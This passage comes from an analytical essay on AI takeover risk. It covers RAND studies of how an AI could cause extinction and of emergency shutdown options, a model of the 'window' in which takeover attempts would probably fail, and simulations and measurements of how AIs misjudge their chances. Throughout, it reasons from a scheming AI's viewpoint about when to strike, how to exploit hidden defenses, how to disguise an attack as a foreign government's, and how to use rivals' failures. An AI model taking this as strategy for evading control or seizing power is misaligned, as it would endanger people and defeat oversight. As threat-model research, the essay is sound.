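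Karnofsky's reply about the balance of power depends on his assumption that the AIs coordinate. His argument supports a coordination advantage, or a unilateral one if all the copies count as a single agent. It does not show that one company's AI could defeat the AIs of all the others. He also argues that a large enough population would probably succeed, but he doesn't estimate the probability. Recruiting allies, hiding a server farm and building weapons could each go wrong. A population of AIs that would beat humanity six times out of ten would be a terrible danger but would still be inside the window. His argument makes it plausible that AIs individually not much more capable than humans could reach the window's upper edge, if they are numerous enough and agree on what they want.

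### What it would take to kill everyone

In 2025, RAND, an American research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied the narrower question of whether an AI could kill every human, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tried to disprove this by working out how an AI could use nuclear war, disease or climate change to kill everyone.

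They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not cause human extinction. Even an AI that launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads could not target everyone directly, would raise less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and could not irradiate all the usable farmland. Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and they thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, and the AI would then have to kill the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but a few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, would be enough.

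The team found that an AI would need four things in every case: extinction as an objective, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to hide its actions for long enough and persuade people to help it, and the ability to keep going without humans. Vermeer thinks it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

An AI can take control of the world without killing everyone, so these results don't carry over directly to takeover. A few hundred thousand scattered survivors might rebuild the species, but they would have little chance of defeating an AI that still had factories and weapons. An AI could also leave almost everyone alive and rule by threats. The finding that nuclear weapons could not cause extinction is therefore weak evidence about whether they could help an AI take over. An AI also has less need to operate without humans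 in a takeover, since it could make the people it ruled maintain its power stations.

### The success curve

Carlsmith notes that whether an AI "can" take over is really a matter of probability. There may be no moment when AIs acquire a decisive strategic advantage, only a series of systems that are each more likely to succeed than the last. A simple S-shaped curve can represent this. Let c be the AI's capability and d the capability at which it would have an even chance against the defenses it meets. Its chance of success is

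p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(c − d)))

where k is the steepness of the curve. An AI far below d has almost no chance, one far above it almost always wins, and extra ability makes the most difference near the middle. This curve is an illustration. It doesn't come from Carlsmith, Karnofsky or RAND, and the values of k used below are assumptions.

On this curve, each additional unit of capability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor, exp(k). Chess ratings use a curve of the same shape, in which every 400 points of lead multiplies a player's odds by ten.

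The natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), is called the logit of p. Rearranging the formula gives the capability needed for any chance of success:

c = d + logit(p) / k

The upper edge is at d + logit(0.95) / k, or about d + 2.94 / k. The lower edge is at d + logit(b) / k, where b is the AI's break-even probability. Subtracting one from the other gives

width = (logit(0.95) − logit(b)) / k

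The table applies this to the break-even probabilities from the extended Saklakov model, to the AI that gambles on a 1% chance, and to two assumptions about how fast the odds improve with each generation of AI.

| Break-even probability | Width | Generations, if each doubles the odds | Generations, if each multiplies the odds by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5 / k | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| 14% | 4.75 / k | 6.9 | 2.1 |
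| 40% | 3.35 / k | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| 56% | 2.7 / k | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| 88% | 0.95 / k | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The steepness of the curve affects the width of the window as much as the AI's willingness to gamble does. An AI that needs a 56% chance of success has a wider window on the gradual curve than an AI that would accept a 1% chance has on the steep curve.

The formula for the window's width doesn't contain d. If better defenses raise d by two units and the AI knows about them, it must be two units more capable both for an attempt to be worthwhile and for it to succeed almost always. The window moves up but stays the same width. People still benefit because AIs reach both thresholds later. But the AIs that fail inside this higher window are more capable, so their failed attempts could do more damage.

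Defenses that the AI underestimates widen the window. Suppose a developer has a secret monitoring system that cuts the AI's odds of success to a tenth of what the AI believes they are. The AI starts making attempts at the same capability as before, but its odds must improve by a further factor of ten to reach the upper edge. If each generation improves the odds tenfold, the window is one generation wider. An AI that breaks even at a 56% chance of success would make its first attempt when its real chance was about 11%. A successful bluff narrows the window, because an AI that thinks the defenses are stronger than they are will wait longer. If it overestimates them by enough, it may not make an attempt until it is at or above the upper edge.

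This creates a tradeoff for developers. Advertising their defenses may deter attempts for a time, but the AI can plan around what it knows. If developers hide their defenses, they are more likely to see an attempt fail, but they risk provoking one that the AI would not have made if it had known its true odds.

The window also widens if success rises more gradually with capability, which means a smaller k. Luck and randomly timed inspections would both make the rise more gradual, because a strong AI might be caught and a weak one might get through. For an AI whose break-even chance of success is below 50%, a more gradual curve moves the window's upper edge up and its lower edge down, so the first attempts come from less capable systems.

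### Hardened systems and human guards

Hardening means making computers, weapons and infrastructure more difficult to break into or misuse. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligent AI would have to operate within the constraints of computation, information theory and physics, contrary to the assumption that it would be all but omnipotent.

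*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on their work, agrees that the approach deserves attention but finds the proposed safeguards weak. These include air gaps (keeping a computer off any network), metal enclosures that block signals, bandwidth limits, and encryption. The commentary points out that the Stuxnet worm crossed an air gap and that people can defeat enclosures and encryption by manipulating whoever has access. It also warns that hardening might take years, which would be too slow if AI progressed quickly.

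The commentary offers more hope for requiring several people to approve a dangerous action. If an AI had a 20% chance of persuading each guard, it would have only a 0.8% chance of persuading all three, provided their decisions were independent. But a single forged emergency order might convince all three, in which case the second and third guards would add very little protection. The commentary leaves open whether the chance of persuading every guard could be made tiny.

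Hardening should mostly raise d and move the window up. An AI that writes or tests much of a company's software will probably know the company's defenses well, so they are unlikely to surprise it. Hidden flaws could even make the defenses weaker than people think. Karnofsky suspects that such flaws are common and that finding them doesn't take exceptional skill.

The curve always approaches 100% as capability increases, but physical or mathematical limits could keep the actual chance of success lower. If some safeguard kept it below 80% however capable the AI became, the range would have no upper edge. An AI that breaks even at 56% might then attempt takeover, and often fail, at any capability above its lower edge, while an AI that needs an 88% chance would never try. In *Option control*, Carlsmith describes the best case, where no option available to the AI has a non-trivial probability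 of leading to takeover. Its motives would then be irrelevant to avoiding takeover. He adds that people discussing alignment often assume this is unattainable with superintelligence.

### Biosecurity and the easiest route

Vermeer recommends better pandemic surveillance, fewer nuclear weapons and restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases, partly because these measures would help whether or not AI caused the danger. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would also make it harder for an AI to obtain a pathogen. Each measure hinders only some plans, so an AI might still succeed with a different one.

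Suppose an AI would have an even chance of takeover at capability 4 if it used a pandemic, at 5 if it hacked military systems, and at 6 if it recruited human allies. It would choose the pandemic, so d is 4. If biosecurity raised the difficulty of a pandemic from 4 to 9, the AI would turn to hacking and d would rise only to 5. If people improved the defenses against hacking first, d would stay at 4. The next easiest route limits the benefit of any one defense, so adding up the benefits of separate defenses overstates how much safer people are.

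The number of routes also depends on what counts as success. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* describes a hypothetical AI that kills 1% of the world's population and frightens the rest into submission. Isolated communities, which were the main obstacle to extinction by disease in the RAND study, would do much less to stop this plan. The AI might use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, poison food and water, or hack self-driving cars, and the commentary suggests that people probably could not protect against all of these.

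Within a single route, however, several steps may all have to succeed. An AI might need to gain control of physical systems, keep its plan secret, survive the response and manage without human help. If each of these four steps independently had an 80% chance of success, the whole plan would have only a 41% chance. To reach 95% overall, each step would need about a 98.7% chance.

Adding steps to a plan gives it more ways to fail but doesn't necessarily widen the window, because an AI that knows about the steps will wait until it is more capable before trying. If each of the four steps follows the same success curve and the AI breaks even at a 56% chance of overall success, the window is about 2.5 / k wide, slightly narrower than the 2.7 / k for a single step. The difficulty of takeover is therefore not enough to predict a long series of failed attempts, since the AI would also have to overlook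 some of the difficulties or accept poor odds.

### Emergency shutdown

If an attempt begins, people could try to cut off the AI's computing power or communications. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the internet, and specialized AI tools for fighting the rogue AI. Vermeer chose options that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. For each, he reviewed the technical literature and listed the conditions it would need to work.

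A nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground produces a pulse that can damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that subjecting a tenth of the world's land to a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. The damage is very hard to predict, partly because buildings can shield the electronics inside them. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside it tenfold. The attack might destroy the power grid that people need while the AI's shielded machines kept running. Other nuclear powers might also mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

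Shutting down the internet looks easier but might not stop a capable AI. The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organizations, nine of them headquartered in the United States. If all the servers went down, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Disrupting the system that routes traffic between networks would require control of nearly all the largest network providers, most of which are probably outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the 10–20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic, but private networks and satellites would still work. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from infected machines without using the internet.

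Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution once an AI that poses an imminent catastrophic threat has spread around the world or is about to, so prevention and planning are essential. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data center, which might be enough to stop an attempt in its first hours. The difficulty d may therefore drop sharply once an AI escapes, and much of its chance of success could depend on whether anyone notices before then.

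RAND also tested how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. The participants, who included current and former government officials and policy analysts, played senior members of the US National Security Council. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that it was unclear who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

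Participants' preferred response depended on who they thought was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they would consider it an act of war and want to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would want China's help to lock down networks quickly. They regarded these responses as incompatible. They also thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down infected machines and had no adequate plan for doing so. Some measures seemed worthwhile in either case, including isolating suspect data centers and hardening military communications.

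These exercises can't show how likely such an attack would be to succeed, because they record what a few people thought in an invented crisis, and the scenario required the AI to spread before anyone identified it. They do suggest that how useful a shutdown plan is depends on how quickly people can work out what is happening. An AI might gain more time by making its attack look like the work of a foreign government than by improving its hacking.

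If people get better at shutting AIs down, they may also do it more readily in ordinary times. If that lowered the AI's break-even probability from 56% to 14%, as in the extended Saklakov model, the window would widen from 2.7 / k to 4.75 / k. The first attempt would then come from a less capable AI than before, unless the improved ability to shut AIs down also cut the AI's odds of success to about an eighth of what they were. Developers could avoid this by reserving emergency shutdown for AIs they catch making an attempt, if they can convince the AI that they will keep to that policy.

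### AIs as defenders

Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than nuclear pulses or an internet shutdown, though still highly speculative. One kind, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. Another, hunter/killer AI, would track the rogue AI from machine to machine and delete it. The defenders could run these tools in large data centers while the rogue AI had to scavenge for computing power. But a tool with strict limits on its behavior might lose to a rogue AI that has none, and removing those limits might make the tool itself dangerous.

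Defensive AI differs from the other defenses because it improves as AI improves. A better model can help an attacker find a flaw in a system, but it can also help the system's owner fix the flaw first. Suppose that for every unit of capability the attacker gains, the defenses raise d by a units. The attacker's advantage then grows by only 1 − a units, and the width becomes

width = (logit(0.95) − logit(b)) / (k(1 − a))

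If a is 0.5, the window is twice as wide as it would be against fixed defenses, even if the AI knows exactly what the defenses are. If a is 1, the AI's chance of success stays the same however capable AI becomes. An AI whose chance stayed at 30% would then remain in the window indefinitely if it was willing to accept those odds. Carlsmith describes something like this, a world where power stays widely distributed and defenses keep improving, so that no single AI could ever take over.

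Such a world depends on the defending AIs staying on the humans' side. If they are also misaligned and able to coordinate with the attacker, the humans could lose most of their protection at once. Suppose an AI has a 95% chance of success if the defending AIs join it and a 2% chance if they don't. If there is a 30% chance that they will join, its overall chance of success is about 30%. If it became capable enough to double its chance of winning alone, from 2% to 4%, its overall chance would rise by less than two percentage points. If the probability that the others join rose from 30% to 60%, its overall chance would rise to about 58%, and an AI that breaks even at 56% would then have reason to act.

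## How many systems could try, and how well they judge their chances

An AI considering a takeover attempt has to estimate its chance of success, and it may get this wrong. If many AIs are considering it at once, the first attempt will tend to come from the one that most overestimates its chances. So even if most of the AIs judge their chances well, the first attempt could come long before any of them is likely to succeed.

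### The most overconfident AI moves first

In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024) simulated a thousand misaligned AIs that are secretly preparing to take over. The title refers to a video-game player who charges into battle while his teammates are still planning, and gets them all killed. Each AI estimates how many years of preparation would give it a good chance of success, such as 80%, and attempts a takeover after that many years. Every AI actually needs ten years. The estimates are right on average and normally distributed with a standard deviation of two years, so about two-thirds of them are within two years of the truth.

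Most of these AIs estimate fairly well how many years they need, but the date of the first attempt depends only on the lowest estimate. Among a thousand AIs, one will usually be more than three standard deviations too optimistic. In one run, the lowest estimate was about three years. Over many runs, the first attempt most often came at about 3.8 years, and it never came close to the ten years the AIs needed. Economists call a similar effect the winner's curse. When several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain value, the highest bidder is often the one that overestimated its value most.

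With only ten AIs, the most common date for the first attempt moved to 7.5 years, and that attempt was still almost never well prepared. With three, the first attempt had a decent chance (12.5%) of being on time. From the histogram, titotal judged that it was equally likely to be at least four years early, but the exact probability of that is about 7%.

The table gives the average dates, which are a little earlier than the most common ones because some runs have very early attempts. The last column adds the assumption, which is not in the simulations, that each further year of preparation doubles an AI's odds of success.

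| Number of AIs | Average date of the first attempt | Chance that it is on time | Chance of success at the average date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 years | practically zero | 4% |
| 10 | 6.9 years | 0.1% | 32% |
| 3 | 8.3 years | 12.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10 years | 50% | 80% |

The AIs in these runs all start preparing at the same time. In another simulation, developers release them one after another over five years. Over that period, the preparation time an AI actually needs falls from ten years to one, and the standard deviation of AIs' estimates of that time falls from three years to one. Later AIs are therefore better at takeover and forecasting, but earlier ones have a head start. In 10,000 runs, the median first attempt came after 1.7 years, and the median attempt was 7.6 years too early.

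The AIs did win one version of the simulation, in which developers release AIs over 50 years. Over that period, the preparation an AI needs falls from 100 years to one, and the standard deviation of its estimate falls from ten years to a tenth of a year. The last AI is ready about 51 years after the first release. To act before then, an AI released on the first day would have to underestimate its 100 years by 49, or almost five standard deviations. When titotal cut the initial requirement to 70 years, the same AI had to be wrong by only 19 years, less than two standard deviations, and the first attempt was again premature. So the AIs win if they improve quickly and even the overconfident early ones expect to need a very long time. Titotal thinks this is unlikely, and adds that it would give people longer to discover the plots.

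The number of attempts also depends on how many AIs are misaligned. If nearly all of them are, people should expect a great many premature attempts. If misaligned AIs are rare, premature attempts will be rare too, but people will have many well-behaved AIs to help them.

### Near-copies make the same mistakes

The simulations' most doubtful assumption is that each AI's error is independent. A thousand copies of one model, given the same information, would probably make nearly the same estimate.

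Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, expects the first advanced AIs to be very similar. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so its developer will run many copies and adapt them to different jobs, and most other organizations will buy access instead of training their own. Those that do train their own, such as a government that doesn't want to rely on a foreign model, will probably imitate a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use each generation to help build the next, which will tend to preserve the earlier generation's aims. By the time less careful groups can match the first advanced AI, the leading systems will be far more capable.

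Hubinger concludes that advanced AIs will probably be either all aligned or all misaligned to about the same degree. If they are misaligned and their developers miss it during training, the AIs can easily coordinate, wait for the best moment and act together. They also have less reason to avoid replacement, since their successors will probably have similar goals. He therefore expects that, by default, there will be no warning shot from deceptive AIs.

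The effect of similarity on the simulations is easy to work out. Split each AI's error into a part that all the AIs share and a part of its own. If σ is the standard deviation of the whole error and ρ is the shared fraction of its variance, each AI's own part has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ). The average date of the first attempt is then

T − mσ√(1 − ρ)

where T is the preparation really needed and m is the number of standard deviations by which the most optimistic AI typically misses. For a thousand AIs, m is about 3.24. With T at ten years and σ at two, the average is 3.5 years if the errors are independent and about 8 years if 90% of the variance is shared. Four AIs with independent errors would produce about the same average, so in this respect a thousand near-copies behave like four separate AIs.

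| Shared fraction of the variance | Average date of the first attempt | Chance that it is on time | AIs that have made an attempt a year later, if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5 years | practically zero | 3 |
| 50% | 5.4 years | 0.1% | 6 |
| 90% | 8.0 years | 14% | 48 |
| 99% | 9.4 years | 37% | 960 |

Similarity makes the first attempt later on average and brings the other attempts closer to it. It also makes the date much harder to predict, because a large shared error moves every AI's estimate at once. In the 90% case, if the shared part of the error makes the AIs four years too optimistic, the attempts begin at about year four and will probably all fail, whereas if it makes them four years too pessimistic, the attempts begin at about year twelve, when the AIs are more capable than a takeover requires. Hubinger's conclusion therefore requires the AIs to be similar and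 also to either judge their chances correctly or be too cautious.

Similar AIs might still have different goals. One critic of Hubinger's argument expected developers to use similar algorithms but very different data for fine-tuning (the extra training that fits a model to a particular job), and thought this could affect alignment. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system mostly specifies which task it should do. The critic also noted that people are built very similarly and still fail to cooperate, and that even identical AIs could conflict if they had selfish goals.

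Copies can also behave differently because their situations differ. *could a single rogue ai destroy humanity* predicts that somebody's instance of a superintelligent AI will eventually go rogue, whether because a user tells it to, it misinterprets a command, or it "snaps". If this is right, the number of chances for an early attempt depends on how many instances are running and how varied their circumstances are, even if they all share the same weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model).

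### Whether language models can predict their own success

Nobody can yet measure how accurately an AI would estimate its chance of takeover, but several groups have measured how well language models predict their success at ordinary tasks. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families whether they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were somewhat better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, but among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident.

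A second experiment tested whether the models acted on their estimates. The researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, chosen so that the model could solve about half. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The model could decline any contract and see how its earlier ones had turned out. All the models remained overconfident even after repeated failures, but some, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, learned to decline more contracts and made much more money.

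Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given what they believed, and that many models were averse to risk. Their bad decisions came from inflated estimates of their chances of success. An AI like this could weigh the risks sensibly and still attempt a takeover at poor odds because it underestimated them.

The overestimates can be very large on longer tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three leading models 100 difficult software tasks, then asked a second instance of the same model to estimate the chance that each solution was correct. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77%, but 22% of its solutions were correct. The figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

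Overestimates of this size would make the window much wider. Gemini's average estimate implies odds about twelve times its real odds, and Claude's about four times. Suppose an AI breaks even at a 56% chance of success and overestimates its odds of takeover by a factor in this range. It would become willing to try once its real chance reached a threshold between about 10% and 23%, depending on the factor. If each generation multiplies the odds by ten, its window would be 1.8 to 2.3 generations wide, compared with 1.2 for an AI that knew its odds. This is only an illustration, because an AI that is overconfident about repairing software may not be equally overconfident about takeover.

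The size of the error also depends on how and when researchers ask. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs lowered its overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points, and a scheming AI could examine its own plan in the same way. When Kaddour and colleagues asked models during a task, their confidence usually fell as the work went on. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5 expected to succeed 17% of the time, below its real success rate. But its confidence fell somewhat more on tasks it later solved than on tasks it failed. An AI with this pattern might abandon good plans at least as often as bad ones.

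Weaker models seem to be worse at judging their chances of success. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, compared GLM-5.2, a large model, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device. They asked each model to estimate its chance of completing command-line tasks before it began. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the small models overestimated theirs by 22 and 38. On a harder set of tasks, all three lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell. The weakest model gave itself an 88% chance of completing one task, then failed all 32 attempts.

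This fits the guess in titotal's essay that the worst forecasters will also be the worst at conquering the world. If so, the first attempt would come from an AI that is too optimistic and less capable than its rivals, so its chance of success would be even lower than in the basic version of the simulations, where all the AIs are equally capable. The evidence is thin, however, because the comparison covers only three models, one of which is a further-trained version of another.

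There is also some evidence that models from different companies share errors. Before anyone attempted the software tasks, the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested agreed in 87% of cases on whether the attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. This shows a shared tendency to expect success, whereas the correction for near-copies assumes that estimates are right on average and that the shared error could go either way. If AIs share a bias toward optimism, even perfect copies would attempt a takeover too early, and their similarity would not protect them from failing.

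Developers may be able to train this overconfidence away. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state its chance of success at each step of a simulated household task, and rewarded it when that estimate was close to the eventual outcome. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from 42 percentage points to below 12. The model learned to recognize from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at telling which attempts at the same task were going well.

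This training required many attempts with known outcomes. An AI can't practice takeover in the same way, because each real failure might be its last. It could practice parts of a plan, such as breaking into computers or persuading people, and it might learn something from simulations. But it would then have to judge how the parts would work together against defenders, without having seen this in any practice run.

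### Would a capable AI know its limits?

Peter McCluskey, who writes about AI and forecasting, imagines the first AI to make a serious attempt as something like a child with an IQ of 200 and unusual access to resources. It might be better than the US government at tasks where it gets plenty of feedback, such as influencing public opinion. It would be worse at fighting a war, because it would have few chances to test its ideas about cause and effect, so it might rely on weak evidence, such as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's claims about how easily a superintelligence could build advanced nanotechnology.

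McCluskey expects an AI that wrongly believes it can take over to appear before one that can. He assumes that AI progress is at most about five times faster than in the recent past, that AIs are not much more cautious than people, and that the leading AIs differ at least as much as they do now. On these assumptions, he gives something like this scenario a chance of more than 10%. In some of the outcomes he considers, people shut the AI down, or it stops working because it cannot maintain its hardware. In others, the damage sets civilization back a century or kills everyone, including the AI's potential successors.

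Titotal's essay makes the same argument about uneven abilities with a deliberately silly example. Suppose engineers copy the mind of a bricklayer called Bob, who gambles, drinks and believes that the Earth is flat. The copy would be a general AI by most definitions, and its owners could run it millions of times at great profit, but any plan it made to conquer the world would probably fail. The example shows only that being widely useful doesn't guarantee good judgment about everything. An AI could likewise be brilliant at mathematics and foolish about geopolitics.

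One reader found it hard to believe that an AI so intelligent could be so wrong about something so important. The reader expected training to remove badly calibrated AIs, for example because they would lose money trading stocks. The reader also thought the selection of overconfident AIs would be much weaker with five AIs than with 500. McCluskey had already granted that an AI would become well calibrated if it took long enough to mature, but he doubted it would have the time, because others with different aims might act first.

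An AI could also correct for the winner's curse by reasoning that, if it is about to act first, it has probably overestimated its chances the most. In the simulation with a thousand AIs, each would need to add about six and a half years to its estimate, and the first attempt would then come at about year ten on average. But the first attempt comes that late only if every AI makes the correction. If ten don't, one of them makes the first attempt at about year seven. An AI would also have to know roughly how many others are plotting and how much their estimates vary, and AIs that are hiding from people might find this hard to learn from one another.

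In the discussion of Hubinger's argument, one participant separated three abilities: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether one is able to take over. If AIs can deceive people and judge their own chances before they can take over, the first attempt will probably succeed, even if all three abilities improve gradually, because AIs will hide until they know they are strong enough. This is a better reason to expect AIs to wait than general intelligence alone, because it depends on the order in which particular abilities appear. Current models' errors on programming tasks suggest that self-assessment can lag well behind other skills. But the gap could close before any AI has a serious chance of takeover, and Barkan and colleagues warn that future models' calibration could improve rapidly.

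### Rivals and the pressure to act early

An AI may act at poor odds because it correctly expects its prospects to get worse, as in Sotala's "wars of the desperate AIs". The blogger behind the Leeroy Jenkins simulations built a simple model of this in another essay, as a "battle royale" among AIs with incompatible aims.

In this model, an AI has to defeat humanity and then every other AI. If it can defeat humanity with probability P, and N equally strong AIs then fight over the world, its chance of ending up in control is

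P / N

The AI's chance of success (P) and the number of rivals (N) both grow with time. If P grows faster, the AI should wait until P levels off and then act before more rivals appear. If N grows faster, the AI should act immediately, however small P is.

Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of defeating humanity (P) and is the only system that could try (N = 1), and that its overall chance of winning is P divided by N. If P doubles each year and N grows by half, then after six years P is 64%, N is about 11 and the AI's overall chance is 5.6%, so waiting improves its odds. If instead P grows by half each year and N doubles, its overall chance after six years is below 0.2%, and it would have done better to act at the start. An AI that improves slowly is therefore more likely to make an early attempt than one that improves quickly. An AI may also count its developer's next model as a rival. If an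 AI wants blue paperclips and engineers adjust its successor to want red ones, the older version gets nothing it wants when the successor wins.

Rivals can also make takeover harder. If one AI comes close to winning, all the others have reason to help humans stop it. An AI might expose a competitor's plans to gain people's trust. A more patient AI might even arrange for a competitor's failed takeover attempt to cause a disaster that kills hundreds of people, so that governments slow the development of new AIs and the patient AI has more time to carry out its own plan.

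The model assumes that the AIs must fight to the end. A reader objected that an AI wanting red paperclips and one wanting blue could agree to make purple ones, or divide the world in proportion to their strength. Another reader doubted that the AIs could enforce such an agreement, since two human superpowers can't guarantee world peace by signing a contract. titotal argues that if a tenth of the AIs were erratic, even the rational ones would have trouble trusting one another, because they couldn't be sure which others were rational.

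An agreement would avoid the final war, but it wouldn't remove the pressure to hurry. For an AI that values every unit of resources equally, a secure 1/N share of the world is worth as much as a 1/N chance of all of it, so each new rival still reduces the share it can expect. Near-copies with the same aims don't put this pressure on each other because they aren't rivals. Hubinger's assumption therefore favors waiting for this reason as well as for its effect on errors.

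### When one attempt sets off others

Once people discover one AI's failed takeover attempt, they will probably inspect similar systems and tighten security. Other misaligned AIs might become desperate, as titotal suggests, and act before the crackdown reaches them. In an invented example, an AI assigned to build a car factory tries to build a secret biological laboratory in the basement and kills several people to cover this up. As soon as the news breaks, several dozen AIs that had seemed well behaved try to escape. People find and shut down all of them, but dozens of people die.

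This could happen even if no AI changes its estimate of its chances, because a higher risk of shutdown makes an attempt worthwhile at worse odds, as in the extended version of Saklakov's model. If many AIs acted within a few days, they might together overwhelm defenders who could have stopped each of them separately. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* calls this a short-term correlation advantage.

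But a failure also gives other AIs information. If the AIs' errors in judging their chances are independent, the first to act was unusually optimistic and the others already expected to need more time, so they learn little from its defeat. If the AIs are near-copies, the defeat suggests that they have all made the same mistake, which gives them good reason to revise their plans. But people will also have good reason to suspect that they all have the same aims, so if the AIs learn that they need several more years, they may no longer be able to count on having that time.

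How people respond to a first failed attempt could affect whether other AIs try too. A shutdown that those AIs could see coming might provoke them, so it would have to reach every similar system at once. If people couldn't act that quickly, they might do better to offer AIs that admit to bad aims something more attractive than deletion, although an AI that had just watched another fail would need a reason to believe the offer.

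### The effects of broader deployment

Deployment breadth covers how many AI systems are in use, how much they differ and how much access they have. The number and variety of systems affect the window differently than their access does.

Suppose a takeover attempt is worthwhile for an AI only if its chance of success is above 56%, and each AI misjudges its odds by a random factor, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of three. Among ten AIs with independent errors, the most optimistic will typically overestimate its odds about fivefold and act when its real chance is about 19%. Among a thousand, it will overestimate them about 35-fold and act when its real chance is about 3.5%. A more varied set of AIs therefore widens the capability range in which an attempt would probably fail, because the first attempt comes at a lower capability. The effect would be much smaller among a thousand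 copies of the same model.

Giving AIs more access can shift the whole window to lower levels of capability. An attempt takes less ability if AIs already run power stations, write security software and advise governments than if they only answer questions. People may also hesitate to switch off systems they depend on. If the AIs know about these advantages, both edges of the window fall together. For example, if this access doubles every AI's odds of success, and each generation of AI also doubles them, both edges arrive one generation earlier. If the AIs don't notice how dependent people have become, they will wait longer than they need to, and the window will narrow.

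Broad deployment of many different AIs could therefore lead to more blunders and also bring forward the date at which some AI could reliably win. The blunders are dangerous too, because an attempt that will probably fail can still succeed. If AIs made twenty separate attempts with a 3.5% chance each, and the defenders learned nothing in the meantime, the chance of at least one success would be about even. If the defenders learned enough from each failure to halve the chance of the next attempt, the total risk would stay below 7%, however many attempts followed.

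## How takeoff speed turns a capability range into time

The window's duration is its width divided by the rate at which AI improves. If the window is 10 points wide on some index of capability and the best systems gain 15 points a year, they spend eight months inside it. At 60 points a year, they spend two months there. Much of the disagreement about duration is therefore about takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

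### Measured rates of progress

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

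METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that models can complete. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, progress on METR's measure accelerated by 40% in October 2024, compared with 90% for the index. A window that would have lasted twelve months at the old pace would last about nine months after a 40% acceleration and about six after a 90% acceleration.

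The table shows the durations of two windows at different rates. The last two rates are hypothetical.

| Rate of progress | 10-point window | 3-point window |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year (models without reasoning) | 20 months | 6 months |
| 15 points a year (roughly the rate since 2024) | 8 months | 10 weeks |
| 60 points a year (four times as fast) | 2 months | 18 days |
| 150 points a year (ten times as fast) | 24 days | 7 days |

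No published index measures the ability to take over, so the widths in this table are invented. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines nearly 40 benchmarks, and a model could do much better on these without improving at hiding a plan or surviving a counterattack. Its ability to take over could also grow faster than its score, for example if its hacking improved faster than its mathematics. The index is also an imprecise measure of general ability. The highest-scoring model in Epoch's data to August 2026, Claude Fable 5, has a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8, so one could not tell from the index whether a model had entered a 3-point window.

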